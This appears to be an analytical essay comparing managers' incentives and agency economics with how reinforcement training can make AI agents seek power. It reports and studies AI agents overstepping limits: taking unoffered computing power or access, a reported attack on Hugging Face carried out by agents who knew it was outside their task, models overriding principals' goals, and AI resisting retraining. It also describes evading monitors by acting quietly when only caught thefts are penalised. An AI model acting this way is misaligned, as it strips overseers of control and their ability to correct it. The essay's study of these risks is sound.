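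Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, tried to separate a manager's effect on company policy from the effect of the board's decision to hire her. They studied companies whose chief executive left for reasons outside the company's control. If every executive imposes a personal style, policy should change unusually sharply after any change of executive, whatever the reason for it. They found no unusual change after these departures. After other departures the changes were abnormally large, and they were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. New executives may therefore change a company's policies, but largely in ways that the board expected when it chose them, so the changes would reflect the board's selection more than the executive's habits.

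Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not transfer their styles between employers, and that the usual statistical test for such styles is inappropriate. For example, suppose a manager's first company makes three more acquisitions a year than normal while she is there, and her second makes the normal number. The test may record her average of 1.5 above normal as her style, even though the difference did not carry over to her second company. Bertrand and Schoar's results held up in further checks, including one that reduced each manager's time at a company to a single observation.

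Departures that companies did not choose are the better evidence about cause, but they don't settle the question. A board that unexpectedly loses a chief executive it liked may look for another one like her, in which case her departure would not reveal her habits even though they were real.

Later research also suggests that individuals matter. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) found that many chief executives' deaths cause large changes in the share price. Shareholders evidently thought that some of these executives added value and that others were overpaid or wrong for the company. But an executive can be valuable for her skill or contacts without having any particular habit. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) followed managers between companies and found that they helped explain how exposed each company was to market-wide swings.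 This study also relies on managers who changed employers, so it may face some of the same objections.

Research on early careers comes closer to showing how a disposition forms. In a paper first circulated in 2011, Schoar and Zuo compared chief executives according to the state of the economy when they started work. Those who had started in a recession ran their companies more cautiously. They invested less in equipment and research, borrowed less and kept overheads lower, and their companies earned a similar return on assets. Executives don't control the economy, and decades may pass between their first job and running a company, so a lasting effect of early experience is a reasonable explanation.

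Another possible explanation is that a recession affects which jobs are available, and first jobs affect later promotion. Schoar and Zuo found that people who began at one of the ten companies that produced the most chief executives went on to run larger companies and earn more. Managers who started their careers in a recession might have ended up at cautious companies because cautious boards chose them.

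None of this research measured which behaviour had earned the managers their earlier rewards. It offers some evidence that experience can shape managers for life, but hardly any that rewarding managers for results gives them a lasting desire for influence.

### How a score changes a model

With a trained model there is no doubt that rewards change later behaviour, because that is how the training procedure works. Developers often use a family of methods called policy gradients. A model's policy is the probability that it will take each possible action in each situation, written π(*a* | *s*) for action *a* in situation *s*. These probabilities depend on the model's adjustable numbers, θ. After an attempt with score *R*, the simplest method changes θ, for each action the model took, by

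Δθ = η(*R* − *b*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

The last part, ∇log π(*a* | *s*), is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. The baseline *b* is usually the average score on similar attempts, and η sets the size of the step. If an attempt scored above average, every action in it becomes slightly more likely, including those that contributed nothing, and if it scored below average, every action becomes slightly less likely. Useless actions appear in good and bad attempts alike, so over many attempts the changes to their likelihood tend to cancel.

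Suppose a model repairs software and can give itself extra computing power that nobody offered it. It succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts with the extra power and 50 per cent without. At first it takes the power 10 per cent of the time, for no particular reason. Its average score is then

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.52

Attempts in which the model takes the extra power score 0.18 above this average, and the others score 0.02 below it. Training therefore reinforces taking the power and discourages abstaining.

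Let *p* be the probability of taking it, and let θ be a single number, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The average change in θ per attempt is then

η × *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.7 − 0.5)

which is 0.018η when *p* is 0.1. The push depends on how much the extra power helps and also on how often the model already takes it. With small steps, a model that starts at 1 per cent needs about seven times as many attempts to reach 10 per cent as it then needs to get from 10 to 50 per cent. If it never takes the power, training has nothing to reinforce. And if the power made no difference to success, the average push would be zero.

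A Soviet director kept a reserve of steel because he expected it to protect his bonus, whereas the model would come to take computing power because attempts in which it did so had scored better. The model doesn't have to want computing power at the start or know that anyone is scoring it. Its training resembles habit formation in that a single agent changes, but also selection in that the model tries many variations and training keeps the ones that scored well.

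### What managers have that models lack

A bonus works on a manager because she already wants money. She can keep it and spend it on things unrelated to the warehouse, and once she is rich enough she may stop caring about bonuses. Training, by contrast, uses a model's score to calculate a change in its parameters, θ, and only that change remains.

A model already has tendencies before outcome-based training begins, because it has learned to imitate human writing. That writing is full of ministers fighting for bigger budgets, managers outmanoeuvring their rivals and usurpers taking thrones. A model can reproduce this behaviour even if nobody has rewarded it for gaining anything. In the model that Alparslan and colleagues followed, a quarter of the answers showed instrumental behaviour before any outcome-based training.

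A model trained only by imitation, however, learns to seek power where the text suggests that somebody would, and not because power is useful. When it learns to predict a story in which a thief steals a key, it earns credit for predicting the theft, but no extra credit for the key making a later page easier to predict. Outcome-based training does give credit for what an action leads to. In the earlier example, imitation could explain why the model took the computing power 10 per cent of the time and not 1 per cent, and starting from 10 per cent would make most of the later training unnecessary.

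In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who leads work on advanced AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, suggested that some alarming behaviour in current models may be role-play, in which a model acts like an incompetent evil AI from science fiction. He said that researchers once wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with the research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering out such writing, partly to make models less likely to learn to act like a malicious AI.

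Managers also keep the influence they gain, whereas a model loses whatever influence it gained in an episode when the reset comes. The reset does not undo the change in θ, however, so the model can still get better at gaining influence from one episode to the next.

Developers can then run thousands of copies of the same model. A company's thousand warehouse managers have different histories, so if one learns to hoard staff, the others may not, but copies of a model all start with the same dispositions. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of taking access it should not have. A single copy would do this about once every three years, but among a thousand copies acting independently, at least one would do it on about 63 per cent of days. Copying also makes selection much more powerful, since a company can promote an outstanding manager to only one post at a time, while a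 developer can replace every copy of a model with the version that scored best.

Developers have far more power over a model than any employer has over a manager. They can put the same model through the same situation a hundred times, changing one detail at a time, and they can retrain it or go back to an earlier version. A board cannot undo the effect that three record years had on its chief executive. An AI agent should therefore be easier to correct than an entrenched executive, as long as somebody notices the problem. But developers only find out after training what disposition their choice of examples and scores produced.

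### What the model has learned to want

The update explains why a behaviour becomes more common in training, but not what the model will do elsewhere. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued against the common assumption that a model trained on reward will come to pursue reward. He imagined a person who trains an AI system by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the action, which was probably about rubbish and bins. The system may later learn what the button does, but no press has strengthened a plan to get hold of the button.

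Turner pointed out that training selects for anything that always accompanies high reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If an agent earns reward for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, an agent that seeks the goal and one that seeks red objects would score the same. This counts against some people's reply that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward.

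In 2023 he specified that the essay was about policy-gradient methods that do not use an explicit model of the environment. Critics object that even these methods might produce a network that has itself learned to plan and to pursue reward, so the choice of method does not settle what the model's goals are.

In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would have learned nothing about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers models that pursue reward more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually encouraged a model to alter its own reward function. The model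 did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is weaker evidence about the model's motives than about its behavior, since a model could pursue reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable way to test why a model chose an action.

Turner's argument also applies to influence. The model that learned to take extra computing power might have acquired any of the following dispositions. The last column covers the case where the model's input makes clear that nobody is scoring it.

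| What training left behind | Familiar task, power helps | Familiar task, power is useless | New kind of task, power helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit tied to familiar tasks | Takes it | Takes it | Leaves it |
| A wish to finish the task | Takes it | Leaves it | Takes it |
| A wish for a high score | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A wish for computing power itself | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |

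If the power helps in every training task, all four models behave the same way and receive the same scores, so observing a model in training is not enough to tell which dispositions it has. A real model may combine several of them. The closest human equivalent of the table's last column is moving a manager to another company, and Fee and colleagues found that managers' styles did not carry over when they moved.

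*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes such possibilities as rival motivations, and training can favour any of them that produces high-scoring behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, emphasizes that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes afterwards. It also acknowledges that the model omits an important possibility, which is that a capable AI system might reflect on its motivations and change them. Managers do this too, and no experiment on pay captures it well.

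An AI agent could have a reason to entrench itself that managers don't have. A manager who wants to keep her position fears dismissal, but nobody can rewrite what she wants. An AI system that cared about something might resist retraining that would make it stop caring. In a note to Turner's essay, the researcher Quintin Pope suggests that an AI system might want control of the reward button to prevent changes it would not endorse. The system would then be seeking power without having any interest in reward.

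### Punishing what the grader can see

Developers can also penalize a model for taking resources. Suppose they give a score of 0 whenever they catch the model taking the extra computing power. If they catch it with probability *d*, its average score with the extra power is 0.7(1 − *d*), compared with 0.5 without it. Once *d* exceeds about 29 per cent, taking the power lowers the average score, so training discourages it.

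Some AI safety researchers think that this remedy will eventually fail, because training can penalize only the thefts that are caught. Suppose the model is always caught if it takes the power openly, but only one time in ten if it takes it quietly. If taking it openly scores 0, abstaining scores 0.5 and taking it quietly scores 0.63 on average, training favours taking it quietly. On this view, even deliberate traps would teach a capable agent to recognize traps. Similarly, a prisoner who has given up trying to escape after several punishments will probably still leave if he finds the gate open and the guards gone.

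Critics reply that oversight only has to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically beat it. In the example, developers would need to catch only 29 per cent of the cases in which the model quietly takes resources. But the required rate depends on how much the resources help. If the model still succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with the extra resources but in only 5 per cent without them, developers would have to catch about 93 per cent of cases. Mediocre monitoring is therefore least adequate for tasks that are nearly impossible without extra resources.

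The pessimistic argument is mainly about future systems that plan ahead and get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get much of their ability from imitation, and their training episodes are short. The argument's supporters accept that these differences have probably limited the problem so far, but they expect developers to rely less on imitation and use longer episodes as they try to make models more capable.

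### Short episodes and long plans

Gaining access takes time, so it helps only if enough of the task remains. Suppose a model has a limited number of steps to finish a task, and getting administrator rights takes five steps but then saves one step in every ten. The rights save time overall only if more than 50 steps of work remain. With 30 steps left, they save three, which is less than the five they take to get. With 1,000 steps left, they save about 100. Longer training tasks can therefore reward the pursuit of influence even if developers leave the rest of the scoring unchanged.

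Some researchers expect longer tasks to change models more deeply. A model can do well on a short task by judging each action more or less on its own, but success on a long task depends on the distant effects of early actions, so training increasingly favours choosing actions for their consequences. They expect this effect to grow as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training and as tasks demand more varied problem-solving. A model that has learned to choose actions this way in many kinds of task may do the same in new ones, and resources are useful in most of them. The researchers think imitation offers some protection for now, because it comes first in training and because a model that imitates a decent person can still score well on most tasks.

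Shah was more reassuring in his 80,000 Hours interview. He did not expect developers to train models on year-long tasks, and guessed that they might go up to "a week or a month at most". Wiblin, the interviewer, gives a week as the current maximum in his summary of the episode. Shah said the natural prediction is that a model trained this way will look for chances to get a high score by the end of the week. It would have little reason to develop the much longer-term goals that might lead it to try to take over the world.

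Shah's argument is stronger against a plan for world domination than against the kinds of influence in the human cases. An agent can obtain passwords and recruit other agents well within a week, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Training episodes may also be getting longer. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models could act on their own for days or weeks, although this does not show how long its training episodes last.

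The length of a training episode does not strictly limit how far ahead a model can plan. A ten-year-old may have a thirty-year career plan despite never having waited thirty years for a reward. Shah thinks deception learned on short tasks could plausibly carry over to long ones, but does not consider this the default. Turner doubts that training produces a love of reward, but has written on TurnTrout that systems trained to act autonomously are reasonably likely to have goals that reach beyond the immediate task.

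The separation between episodes may also weaken. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* asks what happens to the model's predictions if AI systems keep learning after release. Suppose an AI agent keeps its contacts and permissions between jobs, and developers keep updating it based on how well each job goes. Access it gained in March could then help it earn a high score in June, and the June update would reinforce how it used that access. To reinforce the original decision to gain access, the developers would have to credit the June score to that decision, either deliberately or by treating all the jobs as one long episode. The agent would then be much like a manager who builds alliances this year to help earn next year's bonus.

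Even long-term goals may not lead to large-scale power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for a threat to humanity needs a strong version of the thesis that agents with very different goals will all tend to seek power. He finds that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes such a version. The model that takes extra computing power could learn to do so even if the general thesis is false. This requires only training tasks in which extra computing power raises the score, and a grader that does not deduct points for taking it.

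## What the economic theory of delegation implies for AI

When an AI agent takes computing power it wasn't offered, its developer loses something, much as head office does when the warehouse manager keeps ten spare workers. Economists have studied for decades how much a principal can lose in this way, and in most of their models the loss is modest. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used that result to argue against Paul Christiano, who had recently described how he thought AI might go wrong.

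Christiano expected people to give more and more decisions to AI systems trained on things that are easy to measure, such as a company's profit, and to keep doing so after the measures had stopped tracking what they wanted. He also worried that some of these systems would seek influence, though he did not expect one malicious machine to take over the world by surprise. He compared influence-seeking systems to corrupt bureaucrats and to companies obsessed with growth, which can come to dominate a large system unless competitors or regulators hold them back.

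An AI system that wanted influence would have good reason to do its job well, because people give more work and more permissions to systems that perform well. People therefore couldn't detect this motive from its scores. Successful chief executives also gain power over their boards through good results, but this system would produce good results in order to gain power.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce such a system, but he thought it very plausible that training would do so by default. The human side of his comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the evidence that officials and managers generally seek growth is mixed.

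Hanson treated the scenario as a prediction about agency rents, meaning what an agent gains beyond the least it would accept for the work. He thought rents would probably grow in proportion to the work. If AI agents became twice as useful, people would lose about twice as much to them and still be left with twice as much. For people to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow far faster than the gains, and he knew of no research on delegation that supported that. Economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational, which he took to mean infinitely smart, and they still find limited rents.

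He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing a more capable minister, and suspected the child would do better.

### How a rent arises and what limits it

Suppose a company hires an agent for a job that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The job succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the agent makes an effort and 50 per cent otherwise. The effort costs the agent 6. If the company could see the effort, it would pay 6 for it and keep 74 on average.

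If the company can see only whether the job succeeded, it has to offer a bonus *b* for success. It cannot fine the agent for failure, so pay is never negative. The agent makes the effort if

0.8*b* − 6 ≥ 0.5*b*

which requires a bonus of at least 20. Its expected pay is then 16, and after the 6 for effort it has a rent of 10. The company cannot avoid this rent, because an idle agent would still collect the 20 half the time. Working has to leave the agent at least as well off as that.

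Now suppose the company cannot observe success in time to pay for it and has to rely on an inspector's report. The report is good 80 per cent of the time if the agent makes an effort and 70 per cent if it does not. Effort makes so little difference to the report that the bonus has to be 60.

| Arrangement | Bonus | Expected pay | Agent's rent | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sees the effort | None | 6 | 0 | 74 |
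| Bonus for success | 20 | 16 | 10 | 64 |
| Bonus for a good report | 60 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| No bonus and no effort | None | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Paying for good reports would leave the company with 32, which is less than the 50 it gets by offering no bonus. It therefore offers none, and the agent earns no rent. Because the company can refuse to pay a bonus, it never gets less than 50, however poor the report is. Imperfect supervision therefore costs it at most 24, which is also the largest rent it would agree to pay.

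Intelligence is not a variable in these calculations, and its effect depends on what the agent is good at. If ability lowers the agent's cost of effort from 6 to 3, a bonus of 10 for success is enough and the rent falls to 5. If the agent is good at making idle work look impressive, it may turn a reliable report into a nearly useless one. A company that knows this will stop paying for good reports, which leaves the agent worse off for having the skill.

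The rent also depends on the agent having no money to forfeit. If candidates for the job could put down a deposit of 10, competition between them would eliminate the rent.

### Small rents and large shares

Some of Hanson's critics replied that Christiano's scenario does not need large rents, and Christiano agreed. AI agents could earn ordinary rents for years, save them, and gain more influence over the future than people have. The harm would come from how they used that influence, which the theory of delegation does not cover. If an agent spent its rent on a weapon and later used it on the principal, an economist's model would include the rent but not the harm from the attack.

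When the company in the example pays for success, it nets 64 from each job and the agent earns a rent of 10. If the company's owners spend nine-tenths of their gain and the agent saves all of its rent, the owners save 6.4 and the agent saves 10. The agent receives less than a seventh of the gains from each job but about three-fifths of the new savings.

This only works if the agent can keep what it earns. Hanson accepted that under some property rules AI systems might eventually control most capital, but considered this a separate and familiar worry. Companies do not normally pay their AI agents, so a rent would have to take some other form, such as spare computing power or a permission that outlasts the task. If the owner switches the agent off after every job, it cannot keep either one.

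Training scores differ a lot from pay because developers can freely add or subtract points. The ban on fines that produced the rent in the example does not apply in training, so the theory of rents fits deployed AI agents with real budgets and permissions better than it fits agents in training.

### Agents that know more than their principals

Hanson's critics also doubted that economists had studied the relevant case, in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search, which included asking several specialists in contract theory, they found only two papers on it. Hanson said that such models exist and do not show huge extra rents. Another participant asked which models he meant, having found none in the five reviews Hanson had cited. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…* (2019) argued that a model in which every agent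 is already perfectly rational cannot show what happens as agents become smarter.

Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do. In the example, the company could protect itself from an unreliable report because it knew how unreliable the report was. Suppose it wrongly believes that an idle agent will get a good report only half the time, and offers a bonus of 20. The agent earns 10 on average by working and 14 by idling, so it idles. Because of its mistaken belief, the company saw no reason to withhold the bonus, and it is left with 50 − 14 = 36, less than if it had offered nothing.

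The mistake costs the company only 14 in this example, but the loss depends on what the company has failed to anticipate. If the agent's way of getting a good report also did damage worth 1,000, the company would bear that too. The critics concede that we learn little from a model like this, because the disaster follows directly from assuming that the agent can take an action the principal has not thought of. Economic theory cannot settle whether AI agents will find such actions, because that is a question about AI.

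Hanson replied that he had claimed only that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied, not that the research proved anything about AI. He pointed out that people can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory, and that many real principals don't know what their agents can do. If that ignorance explained a large share of real failures, he argued, economists would have had good reason to include it in their models.

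He is right that a gap in the research is not evidence of disaster. But the assumptions in dispute are the ones that bounded the company's loss in the example, so they matter. His list of what makes agents difficult to manage applies only partly to AI. It includes hidden actions and easy coordination between agents, both of which played a part in the Hugging Face incident. But it also includes agents being hard to replace, and a company can replace an AI agent with another copy or a competitor's model.

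Researchers can also test AI agents directly. A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but not of the size of the resulting losses, and both models are now old.

Some later writers have used the theory for the opposite purpose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that researchers should use existing concepts from economics to understand AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. In a law review article on AI agents, Kolt (2026) counts information asymmetry, where one side knows more than the other, among the "evergreen agency problems".

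Hanson also objected that people should wait until they knew more about powerful AI. He wrote that the year 1000 would have been far too early to worry about cars. This argument has weakened since 2019, because companies now run AI agents with real permissions and can investigate how those agents fail.

### When the principal can no longer refuse

The child monarch reminded Armstrong of several who were overthrown or confined by their own regents or officials. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, and was probably then killed. The Guangxu Emperor of China spent years under house arrest on the orders of his regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him.

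Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study settings where courts and rivals punish agents who go too far. In politics, where those restraints are often weaker, agents have taken everything from their principals. He concluded that Hanson's argument depends on institutions being able to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, which he did not think we could count on.

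A commenter on the essay noted that a list of deposed child rulers is weak evidence by itself, because it leaves out the regents who handed over power on time, and suggested comparing how often child and adult rulers were deposed. If the rates were similar, a wide gap in ability between ruler and minister would not seem to matter much. But the cases support Armstrong's narrower point that a clever agent can be a disaster when nobody can enforce the agreement.

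Hanson's critics were more optimistic about enforcement, at least for AI agents about as capable as people. They expected that people who could not hold AI agents to their agreements would soon notice and stop using them, which assumes that people would still be able to stop.

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why harmful AI systems might not be corrected or removed. Competition may force a company to keep using a system that its managers distrust. People who profit from the system may lobby against regulating it. It may be unclear whether the system is doing harm, since the numbers it was built to improve will be improving. Society may forget how to manage without it, and eventually the system may resist correction.

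The example can illustrate the first and fourth of these. When the company could pay only for good reports, it refused, because it still expected 50 without a bonus. Suppose rivals who do pay the bonus have taken so many of its customers that refusing now leaves it with 20. Paying leaves it with 32, so it pays, and the agent collects the full rent of 42. The company pays because its alternative has become worse, even though the agent is no smarter than before and the report is no worse.

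Clarke's historical comparison is the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because other chiefs had them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. The British were never the chiefs' agents, so the case provides little evidence about rents, but it shows how a series of sensible bargains can leave people unable to back out.

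### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace tested the argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She did this by replacing AI systems with corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's abilities, and can use this capacity to gain money and power. By the same reasoning, corporations should eventually take control of the future from everyone else.

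Corporations cause real problems, but few people expect them to end civilization. Grace concluded that the argument for catastrophic risk from AI proves too much without an explanation of how AI differs from corporations. She suggested two possible differences: corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to be a threat.

The most common reply is that the record of corporations may be a poor guide to what more advanced AI systems could do, because AI capabilities can grow in ways that a corporation's cannot. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than ours, minds that are better than ours, and groups that achieve more than any of their members. Corporations come closest to the third kind. Hiring a thousand more engineers does not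 make any of them think faster, and a company cannot redesign its employees' brains, but developers can increase both the speed and the ability of an AI system.

This reply would be stronger if ability reliably led to power, but Grace doubts that it does among people. An IQ of 130 is associated with perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income, and the high-IQ society Mensa has little influence. Power also depends on money, allies and a reputation for honesty, which AI systems may lack. However, these comparisons among people cover a fairly narrow range of ability.

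A corporation's human members may do more to keep it in check than the limits of its intelligence do. Workers could slow down or report a Soviet director who kept too much money for himself, and employees today can resign or talk to journalists. But if one copy of an AI model is disposed to go along with a bad plan, the other copies probably are too. Developers might restore part of the check that human employees provide by training some AI agents to report others.

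*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the governments of the United States and China are a better comparison for the most powerful AI systems because they are much more powerful than any company. Governments have started world wars and built nuclear arsenals, so the human record looks less comforting when they are included. Still, governments also depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, and no government has ended civilization.

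### Useful power and power at any price

Thorstad's doubts about the case for a threat to humanity rest on distinguishing three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third is that they will pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

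An agent that finds power useful may also have goals that limit how it gets power. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Grace adds that the effort of gaining power matters too. Controlling the universe would probably help her find romance, but trying to take it over would be a ridiculous way to go about it.

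In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument that agents tend to seek power. In a simple version, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or go through a door and settle in any of three other states. If we assign four different values to the four states at random, the best state is behind the door three times out of four. Most possible sets of values would therefore lead this agent to avoid shutdown.

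Thorstad adds a region called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave once it enters, and where it moves between harmless states such as counting sheep. If 96 of the 100 states are in Dreamland, the best state will be there 96 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would enter Dreamland and do no harm. One could object that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and treat Dreamland like being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but accepting it means no longer counting states, which is how the result about shutdown was reached.

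Thorstad also doubts that random values tell us much about real agents. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are far more ways to harm her than to help her. Developers train an AI system on a great deal of human writing rather than picking its values at random, and Thorstad thinks this makes gross misunderstandings less likely. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

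This answer is evidence that the model can recognize what people would object to, but not that it would hold back when breaking the rules would help it succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried it out anyway. They did nothing close to disempowering humanity, but Thorstad's bank example depends on scruples that govern what he does. Researchers cannot yet confirm that a model has such scruples by asking it.

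Thorstad's criticism also does little to rule out one version of the danger. In the savings example, the agent ended up with three-fifths of the new wealth just by earning an ordinary rent and keeping it, without wanting to control anyone. Similarly, many AI systems, each pursuing a narrow goal and taking a little more access when that helped, might leave people with less and less control, even if none of the systems would sacrifice everything else for power.

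A gradual loss of control would also give people time to notice it and take back the permissions they had granted. The outcome would be catastrophic only if something stopped them, such as the competition and dependence that Clarke describes.
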